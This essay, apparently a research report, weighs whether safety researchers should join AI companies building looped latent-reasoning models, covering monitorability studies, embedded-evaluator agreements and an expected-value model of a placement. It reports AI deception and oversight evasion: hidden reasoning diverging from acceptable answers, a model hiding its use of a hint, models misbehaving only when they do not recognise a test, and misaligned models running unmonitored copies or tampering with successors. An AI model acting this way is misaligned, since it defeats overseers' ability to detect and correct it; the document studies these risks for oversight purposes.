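The first study to focus on safety, *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, April 2026), trained a small Coconut-style model whose hidden reasoning could turn to harmful options while its answers stayed acceptable. A simple classifier detected this 89 per cent of the time from the first hidden step, but only 58 per cent of the time from the sixth, where guessing would give 50. A monitor for such a model would therefore have to check the early hidden steps.

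Ramjee's training run took about eight hours on one graphics chip, yet nobody published such a study in the sixteen months after Coconut appeared. This was probably because few safety researchers thought the idea urgent, since neither secrecy nor a lack of computing power can explain the gap. They had some excuse, because the public models were weak and their hidden steps were often either unnecessary or fairly easy to read. But findings from GPT-2 may not hold for a model with Astra's abilities.

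### What more loops do to monitorability

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang describe *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) as the first systematic study of whether looping makes written reasoning less informative. It did not appear until October 2026, a month after Astra. They mainly used Ouro, a family of looped models with open weights from the Chinese company ByteDance, because anyone running an Ouro model can change the number of loops.

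In five of their eight tasks, the model received the correct answer as a hint, presented as the user's guess. A second model then checked whether the chain of thought admitted relying on the hint. Let $p_0$ be the model's success rate without the hint, $p_1$ its success rate with it, and $m$ the share of successful hinted answers in which the monitor found an admission. The score is

$$\text{monitorability} = \min\left(\frac{m}{(p_1 - p_0)/p_1},\ 1\right).$$

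Suppose a model succeeds 60 per cent of the time without the hint and 90 per cent of the time with it. At least a third of its hinted successes are due to the hint ($0.3/0.9$). If the monitor finds an admission in 20 per cent of all hinted successes, the score is $0.2/0.333 = 0.6$.

The researchers doubled the loops in the smaller Ouro model from the usual four to eight and told it to keep quiet about the hint. The scores fell on three tasks:

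| Subject of the hinted question | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores stayed fairly stable. The declines did not seem to come from the model getting worse at the questions or writing less. But Wang and colleagues at Illinois found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. This second comparison is noisier because the models also differed in training data and methods.

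These results would have been useful to anyone deciding how many loops to allow. They suggest that a team should test each increase, and that a ban on looped models would be hard to justify from this evidence alone. Outsiders might have learned this sooner, since *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had introduced Ouro a year earlier. Huginn could not have replaced Ouro in such a study, because it rarely made meaningful use of the hint and did not reliably follow the instructions. But a study in late 2025 would have needed its own tests, because those the Illinois group borrowed date from 2026.

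The Ouro team also included people working on safety. Tianyu Zhang led its analysis of safety and faithfulness, and Boyi Wei tested how the models handled harmful requests. They could do this before the release, when outsiders did not yet have the weights.

### Waiting for open weights

A company may not reveal a new paradigm until it has a product. Outsiders can then use the product, but they usually can't study the internals of such a model until someone reproduces it and publishes the weights.

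OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, and outside researchers waited about four months until DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Alibaba had released a smaller preview model, QwQ, in November. R1's chain of thought was also readable, unlike o1-preview's.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compares ways to predict, before an open-weight reasoning model finishes reasoning, whether its final answer will be unsafe. The model's internal activity predicted this better than the text of its reasoning did, and the signal appeared early. A researcher without the weights could have read the text, if the company showed it, but not the internal activity.

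This study came out ten months after o1-preview. By then OpenAI had long since decided not to grade chains of thought and had published its own experiments supporting that decision. Outsiders who wait for open weights are too late to affect the first model, but they can still find faults that the company missed and influence the next one.

They also depend on a competitor's willingness to release a similar model openly and on how closely that model resembles the original. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in a consistent language, so a finding about R1's chain of thought may not hold for o1. Astra may be harder to reproduce than o1 was, because nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain how the company built it. If the wait were again four months, a comparable open model would arrive in January 2027, but one earlier case is a poor basis for a forecast.

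### Supplying concepts and tests

Outside researchers can suggest what a company should measure without having access to its models. The July 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, whose two lead authors then worked outside the leading developers, distinguished between tasks on which a model needs to write down its reasoning and tasks on which it only tends to. The distinction matters because a model can more easily stop writing down its reasoning when it doesn't need to do so. OpenAI's November 2026 study measured something close to this need by testing how much models could do without a chain of thought.

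*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* turned such ideas into a reporting standard. Jacob Davies, then on the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge, wrote it with Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They describe monitoring as a sequence of five conditions. First, the model must need a chain of thought for complex reasoning. The other four conditions match the indicators in their audit of developers: readability, faithfulness, detection of harm, and an advantage over watching the model's actions alone. If several fail together, the earliest in the sequence shows where monitoring first broke down.

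Davies and Bearman chose five measurements from 21 candidates, one for each condition, favouring those that were informative, feasible and verifiable by outsiders. Each appears in at least one developer's reports, so a company can't easily claim that reporting them is impossible. But no company reports all five, and most of the published numbers come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat or compare.

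The condition about needing a chain of thought requires more than a test score. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see a model's raw reasoning and the relevant details of its architecture, so that they can check whether it also reasons in other ways. Companies understandably object that competitors could train their own models on the raw reasoning, and that it may contain dangerous information. Companies guard architecture most closely, so outsiders will probably get those details last.

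Public reporting is meant to embarrass companies that let monitorability decline. Astra did embarrass OpenAI, and a US senator pressed Altman about it, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman themselves conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough. Their standard would help outsiders notice a bad design sooner, but someone else would still have to decide not to use it.

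### Building a rival paradigm

Some outsiders would rather replace the dominant paradigm than adjust it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also co-wrote the Ouro paper, has the best-known project of this kind. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without having goals of its own or acting in it. One part would produce theories that fit the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

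Such a system could act as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent takes an action $a$, the guardrail would estimate the risk by averaging over every theory $T_i$ that the data $D$ leave open:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_i P(T_i \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid a, T_i)$$

In an invented example, one theory has a 90 per cent chance of being right and puts the risk of harm at 0.1 per cent, while another has a 10 per cent chance and puts it at 20 per cent. The combined risk is $0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.021$, or about 2 per cent. With a limit of 1 per cent, the guardrail would block the action, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

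In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. It started with about $30 million in donations and more than a dozen researchers. That money can pay for theory and prototypes, but it is much less than the computing cost Transformer gives for a single frontier model. Bengio said at the time that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. LawZero therefore planned to show that the method works and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a far larger version.

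That plan gives an outsider full control over the early design but very little over adoption. Companies have spent years improving the tools for training ordinary language models, and their customers want agents. Someone could even turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal. The guardrail is more likely to be adopted than a complete replacement because a company could add it to the agents it already sells.

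A more recent proposal stays closer to present models. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) suggests dividing a model into compartments to make it easier to monitor. It appeared in November, two months after the release that prompted it. A company would need evidence that the design works at scale before adopting it, and outsiders would struggle to pay for that evidence.

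### Does safety research need frontier models?

Some company leaders argue that safety research depends on the most capable models. Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* gives the need to study frontier systems as a major reason for the company's existence. Altman wrote the same year that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Critics answer that theory and older models are enough for most of this research, and that the companies are making excuses for building more powerful AI.

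An analysis published in 2026 calls these positions the capability-enabled and the capability-independent safety hypotheses, and tests them on 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model followed written rules to score how much each one's main result depended on frontier models.

| What the main result required | All scored work | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or one behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
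| The same, but stronger models made the work better | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The need for frontier models also varies by subject. None of the theory papers required one, and 86.5 per cent of interpretability papers fell in the top row. Research on controlling and monitoring AI systems had the largest share of papers that required a frontier model, at only 8.9 per cent.

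These figures count against the strong claim that outsiders can't do important safety research. But they are rough, because the analyst checked only ten of the scores by hand and agreed with five, though each of the others differed by only one step. The data also leave out unpublished work inside companies, where research that needs a frontier model is most likely to be found. And even if a paper proves its point on a small model, companies may not change any designs because of it.

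Research on latent reasoning gives each side some support. Ramjee needed only GPT-2 to show that a model's hidden reasoning can differ from its answers, but nobody could have measured Astra's loss of monitorability on GPT-2. The Illinois study falls in between. Its researchers had to wait for a more capable model because Huginn reasoned too poorly to test, but they didn't need frontier access because Ouro, a small model, was good enough.

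Work on open reasoning models also fits the middle position. A company had to develop the paradigm before outsiders could study it, but they could then do useful work with a copy. Developing concepts, such as the difference between a model needing to write down its reasoning and tending to do so, requires hardly any computing, so the critics are mostly right about this kind of work. But applying those concepts to a new frontier model requires testing it. Bengio's project can also begin with theory, but his own requirement for a guardrail means the finished product must keep up with the frontier.

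Outsiders can do most of the experiments, but they often don't know which ones a company needs before its next decision. Much of the argument for joining a company is therefore that insiders are more likely to know this.

### Which choices outsiders can reach

| Design choice | What outsiders can do early | What they learn late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to grade the chain of thought | Publish experiments and argue for a common rule | Whether a company follows the rule, or breaks it by accident |
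| What to measure | Design tests and a reporting standard | Results on unfinished models |
| Whether to use a published idea, such as looping | Test it on small open models | That a company has adopted it |
| How many loops to run | Show how the number affects monitorability | The number in a company's model |
| What data to train on | Study the effects on open models | The actual mixture |

Outside researchers do best with choices they can state as a general rule before anyone has built the model, such as "don't grade the reasoning" or "measure monitorability before scaling up". They do badly when the answer depends on a number that only the company knows. For example, a limit on loops that is safe for Ouro might be too strict or too lax for Astra, and an outsider can't tell which.

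Outside researchers could make better use of the time when an idea is public. Even if only one published idea in twenty spreads, testing all twenty on the scale of Ramjee's study would take about 160 hours on a single chip. The main expense would be the researchers' time, and nineteen of the studies might never matter. But the one that did would be ready while a company was still deciding whether to use the idea, and an employee could bring it to the meeting without revealing a secret.

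## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An evaluator who works inside an AI company but is employed by another organization might learn which experiments the company needs and still be free to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting such evaluators in autumn 2026. These evaluators check whether models are safe, and a company can let them do that without giving them access to the team choosing the next architecture.

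### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Outside testers have usually worked on the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the company is about to release. Their access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. By the time there is a final checkpoint, the company has chosen the architecture and paid for the training. A tester who finds a serious fault can ask for a filter, some extra training or a delay, but the company would have to start again to switch to an architecture without loops.

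Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) gives other reasons why these tests miss dangers. A company uses its models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could use that time to run copies of itself without oversight or to tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which a tester can't learn from the model alone. The problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose long before the final checkpoint, and Apollo argues that no test of that checkpoint could have caught it.

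Models have also become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5 per cent of tasks when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises four tests in five, a tester will see misbehaviour on only 1 per cent of tasks. The tester has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 tasks, compared with less than 1 per cent if the model could not recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals.

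Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises a joint paper of the same title, led by Stephen Casper. A black-box tester can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access as well, which lets them inspect the model's parameters and internal activity, retrain it and search for inputs that break it. They also wanted auditors to see how the company built the model, including its code, documentation and training data.

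Deeper access doesn't necessarily come earlier. An auditor with a finished model's parameters and code could work out that the model loops its layers, but the company would already have paid to train it that way.

### What the autumn agreements allow

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic named its first partner, Accenture, six days later and announced METR's placement on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments".

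Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. METR is at the top tier, with access like an employee's and similar publication rights.

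| Placement | Who pays | People and time | What they examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Six people; length unclear | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Findings without approval; Anthropic can redact narrow categories set in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
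| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Not settled when announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Six people for four months | Selected models, unfinished versions, training data and flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | METR | Unclear | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | Unclear |
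| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Model internals during training | Lessons and findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unclear |

The funding of Accenture's work is the most awkward of these terms. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its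 own independent evaluator*.

Good experimental evidence for that view comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved some factories to a system in which auditors were assigned to them, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment alone mattered.

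METR avoids this problem by relying on donors and on public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it still needs the companies' permission to work inside them.

The placements are also small. Apollo's six people will have 24 person-months to examine training, testing and internal use. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He wants Anthropic to let in more evaluators as its models become more capable. This is one executive's prediction, but a small team will clearly have to leave a lot unread.

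### Who controls what the evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over evaluators' publications, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in talks with some evaluators.

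Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

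The companies were worried that evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and forbidding anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That ban would conflict with one of Apollo Research's arguments for outside evaluators, that they can build up rare expertise in detecting scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) and use it at several companies. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is meant to satisfy both sides by separating METR's staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

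An evaluator with a formal right to publish still has a reason to write cautiously if they depend on being invited back, even when nobody demands changes. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They later edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got, but said they had also considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

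Critics of OpenAI's November agreements were more concerned about access. In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes her comments and reports that OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

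OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't give evaluators the access an employee has. It also does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern discreetly, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whose work involved outside organisations. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but he also thinks they plainly fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, but didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

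Anthropic has so far come closer to fulfilling the pledge. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

### Whether evaluators can see the architecture

News reports differ on whether METR's staff can see Anthropic's model architecture, the access that matters most for judging a new paradigm. Reuters lists architecture among the things the staff can't see. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions "certain model architecture details" only as something Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. Under that arrangement, METR's staff could study the design as long as they kept it secret.

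Clubic gives the fullest account of Anthropic's position. Anthropic withholds architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The default therefore restricts what METR can see as well as what it can publish, though calling architecture "off limits" is a little too strong. Anything METR learns through an exception could presumably still be redacted, which would explain CNA's version.

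This fits badly with the purpose of the placement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself, and it promises them deep access to sensitive information that it can't publish. But evaluators will still understand less about architecture than Anthropic does unless someone at the company approves an exception.

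METR also has to know when to ask about a model's architecture. A sudden drop in monitorability would be a good reason to ask whether the next model loops its layers. If the model still does well on the usual tests, METR may have no reason to ask, even though the architecture has changed in a way that will matter when a later team adds more loops. Anthropic could solve much of this problem without revealing a design by telling METR how much consecutive processing a new model can do between written tokens, and promising to report any large increase before training starts.

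Evaluators may learn more under OpenAI's terms. In a November post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says they will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and technical documentation. Anyone who reads the code that runs a model can see whether data pass through a layer more than once. But The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that Apollo will get only part of the code, and that OpenAI can restrict access to protect its intellectual property. Since OpenAI has kept Astra's architecture secret, it may well withhold the files that show it.

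### Assessing a design and having a say in it

An evaluator can understand a design well and still have no influence on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the placements may achieve little if the findings "carry little weight in actual decisions about frontier development". None of the terms made public so far appears to let an evaluator delay a training run, and none requires a company to consult an evaluator before choosing an architecture.

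A company might settle a model's architecture in January, train it to predict text from March to May, and use reinforcement learning from June to September. Staff might start using the model internally in August, before the company releases it in November. These dates are invented, but the order is typical. On this timeline, a team that tests the final checkpoint would arrive in October. METR's first assessment at OpenAI, which covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, would begin between June and September. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look at unfinished versions of the model, so it could catch bad behaviour months before release. But it would still arrive at least five months too late to influence the architecture.

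Apollo's placement also begins after OpenAI has designed the models it will examine, but one of its questions is directly relevant to the next design. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages a model to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo finds that more unwritten reasoning makes subversion harder to detect, OpenAI's architecture team would have a strong reason to limit the loops in the next model. But Apollo will write for the public, and the announced terms don't require that team to respond.

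Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers while a model is still in training, so it may have more immediate influence than the other three organisations, though on training rather than architecture. It may also speed OpenAI up more, because finding out why a training run has gone wrong helps the company finish it. Mowshowitz says the arrangement closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

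Embedded evaluation, as described in Anthropic's Accenture announcement, would involve evaluators earliest in development. The announcement says they can "watch models take shape in training" and follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys them. An evaluator who could actually follow those decisions would see a new architecture while people were still arguing about it. But the tasks announced for Faculty are to evaluate models, attack them and test their safeguards, which mostly requires a model that already exists. SecureBio gets involved even later, when it reviews a finished report.

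So none of the seven placements is known to reach a team that is still choosing a paradigm. There is a good reason to keep evaluators out of that choice, since someone who recommended four loops may be reluctant to report later that four was too many. A company could avoid this by having one outside group advise the architecture team and another assess the resulting model, but it would then have to show its design to a second set of outsiders.

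### What bank examiners and nuclear inspectors can tell us

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks to spot dangerous risk-taking early. Regulators do this because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that the bank can't send away and that can order the bank to change what it does. METR can't give such orders and has to rely on publishing its findings, whereas examiners usually have to keep theirs confidential.

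Even with that authority, resident examiners can become too accommodating. After the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described staff who were afraid to speak up and deferred too much to the banks, which made them slower to look for problems and follow them up. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The report relied on interviews at a single institution after the crisis and had no comparison group of examiners who worked off site, but it is direct evidence from inside the arrangement that Anthropic uses as its model.

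Beim found that some of the pressure came from the examiners' own employer, where people preferred consensus to an awkward finding. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs, later described similar pressure. She lost her job in 2012 after about seven months, and said her superiors had wanted her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this had anything to do with her dismissal, and her lawsuit failed without settling who was right. METR's managers could also be tempted to soften findings, since one harsh report might endanger the organisation's access to several companies.

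Regulators try to limit capture by rotating staff. The agency that supervises US national banks generally replaces the lead examiner at each of its largest banks about every five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long limited its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. If capture can begin within three weeks, these postings look too long, but shorter ones waste more of what people learn on the job. If a newcomer needs six months to understand a system, learning takes up a tenth of a five-year posting, while a four-month pilot ends before the person is ready. Apollo has an advantage here because it had already worked with OpenAI on tests for scheming.

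Nuclear inspectors have much stronger rights than AI evaluators. US regulations require a plant to give them office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid it to warn staff that an inspector is coming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges fees to the companies it regulates, so the industry largely pays for its own inspection, but a company can't choose its inspectors or withhold the fee if it dislikes their findings.

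Access alone did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had developed over years in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant, who could have looked but had not recognised the warning signs as urgent. Embedded evaluators could make the same mistake with an architecture whose dangers nobody understands yet.

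Studies of banking suggest that inspection changes behaviour. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) found that after an on-site inspection, Portuguese banks became about 20 per cent less likely to refinance firms that were surviving only on new loans. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when a US supervisor moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost most of its staff. The savings institutions it oversaw took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. Because the move was unrelated to how risky those institutions were, this is fairly strong evidence that the examiners had been limiting risk.

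The verdict also depends on who does the inspecting. In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule is fixed, differences between the banks are unlikely to explain the gap. If evaluators of AI companies differ as much, a company that picks its own evaluator can strongly influence the verdict, even if every candidate is honest.

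None of these studies compares resident examiners with examiners who only visit, so they can't show what being based inside the company adds. They also concern supervisors who could impose penalties, which METR and Apollo can't do.

Before a company builds a nuclear reactor, NRC specialists review its design and can refuse permission. Resident inspectors later check that the company builds and runs the plant as the licence requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outsiders who do something like the inspectors' job, but no outside body has to approve a new AI architecture before a company trains a model on it.

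## A worked estimate of one placement

A safety researcher with an offer from a team that is developing a new paradigm can put the likely benefits and harms into one rough formula:

$$V = w\,(k\,c\,d\,H - m\,h) - F - O$$

$V$ is the net value of the placement. The table explains the terms inside the brackets and gives illustrative values for two imaginary placements of equal length, one early and one late.

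| Term | Meaning | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | Chance that the paradigm spreads | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| $k$ | Chance that the researcher spots a choice that matters while it is still open | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $c$ | Chance that the team then chooses differently because of the researcher | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| $d$ | Chance that the change lasts | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $H$ | Harm avoided if all this happens | 50 | 50 |
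| $m$ | Counterfactual speed-up, in months | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| $h$ | Harm from each month of speed-up | 10 | 10 |

$F$ is the harm of false reassurance, such as when a regulator relaxes because a respected researcher works at the company. $O$ is the value of the work the researcher would have done elsewhere. Both are outside the brackets because the researcher gives up that work and improves the company's reputation whether or not the paradigm spreads.

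The units of harm are arbitrary, so only the ratios between harms matter. With $H = 50$ and $h = 10$, avoiding the bad design choice is worth as much as a five-month delay.

### The two cases

For the early placement, before $F$ and $O$:

$$0.2 \times (0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 10) = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$$

The researcher has a 1 per cent chance of making a lasting change to a paradigm that spreads ($0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5$). That is worth 0.5, the speed-up costs 0.2, and 0.3 remains. The break-even speed-up is

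$$m^* = \frac{k\,c\,d\,H}{h} = \frac{2.5}{10} = 0.25 \text{ months},$$

or about a week. If the researcher brings the paradigm forward by more than that, the placement does net harm even if $F$ and $O$ are zero. The chance of adoption, $w$, drops out of this calculation because it scales the benefit and the speed-up equally. A low $w$ is still bad for the placement, because it shrinks what remains to cover $F$ and $O$.

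For the late placement:

$$0.9 \times (0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.9 \times 50 - 0.02 \times 10) \approx 0.73 - 0.18 = 0.55$$

The researcher who joins late almost never changes the team's mind, but can see which choices matter and is working on a paradigm that will very probably spread. The break-even speed-up is only about two and a half days, but the assumed speed-up is smaller still, at just over half a day.

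So joining early isn't automatically better. From the early case to the late one, $w \times k \times d$ rises about fifteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.73, while $c$ falls tenfold. If $c$ had fallen to 0.01 instead of 0.02, the late placement would be worth about 0.18, less than the early one. The two placements are worth the same when the late $c$ is about 0.013.

The best time may be in between. Suppose a researcher joins when a company has adopted the idea but is still arguing about the details, with $w = 0.6$, $k = 0.7$, $c = 0.1$, $d = 0.7$ and $m = 0.05$. The placement is then worth about 1.2, more than twice as much as the late one. This assumes that $c$ has only halved while $w$ has tripled, which may be too optimistic.

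Now suppose the researcher could do work worth 0.4 elsewhere. With $F$ still at zero, the value of the early placement falls to −0.1 and that of the late one to 0.15, so the researcher should turn down the early offer and accept the late one.

### How easily the answer changes

The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others fixed, for the placement and the outside work to be worth the same.

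| Input | Early: assumed | Early: break-even | Late: assumed | Late: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| $k$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| $c$ | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| $d$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| $H$ | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| $m$ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.037 |
| $h$ | 10 | 5 | 10 | 18 |

The early placement becomes worthwhile if $c$ is 24 per cent instead of 20, and the late one stops being worthwhile if $c$ is 1.6 per cent instead of 2. Nobody can estimate a researcher's influence precisely enough to distinguish between these values.

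Multiplying guesses also compounds their errors. If each of the five inputs to the benefit ($w$, $k$, $c$, $d$ and $H$) could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of $2^{\sqrt{5}}$, or about 4.7. The early benefit of 0.5 could then be from 0.11 to 2.4, and at the low end it would not outweigh the speed-up.

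A published estimate of this kind contained a much larger error. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, attributed to a forecasting group a 0.75 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, when the group's estimate was 25 per cent, 33 times as high. Hazem added a correction and now endorses the post only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. Understating $H$ by the same factor would reduce the early benefit from 0.5 to 0.015, and nothing in the formula would reveal the mistake.

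### What the evidence says about the inputs

Forecasts exist for something like $w$. *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, concerned models that reason by passing their internal states around a loop instead of writing text. Thirteen forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of a public release by 18 September 2026, and about a 10 per cent chance of none before 2030. The long-run odds are much higher than 0.2, but they cover any company and any such model, so one team's recipe has a smaller chance of spreading.

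The answer also depends on how much looping counts. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets the threshold at 10,000 heavy operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without any readable text in between. Current reasoning models perform up to about 500. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, the Astral Codex Ten post on Astra, supposes for the sake of argument that the model has an effective depth of 180 layers. At five operations per layer, that is 900 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. If the reports about Astra are right, a mild form of looping is already on the market, while the extreme form remains hypothetical.

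The researcher therefore has to use the same definition for $w$ and $H$. Suppose mild looping has a 60 per cent chance of spreading, but fixing its worst design choice avoids only 10 units of harm. With the other early inputs unchanged, a placement to work on mild looping is worth −0.3. Someone who combined the 60 per cent chance with the 50 units of harm from extreme looping would get 0.9 and take the job. People also dispute the size of $H$, as the reactions to Astra showed.

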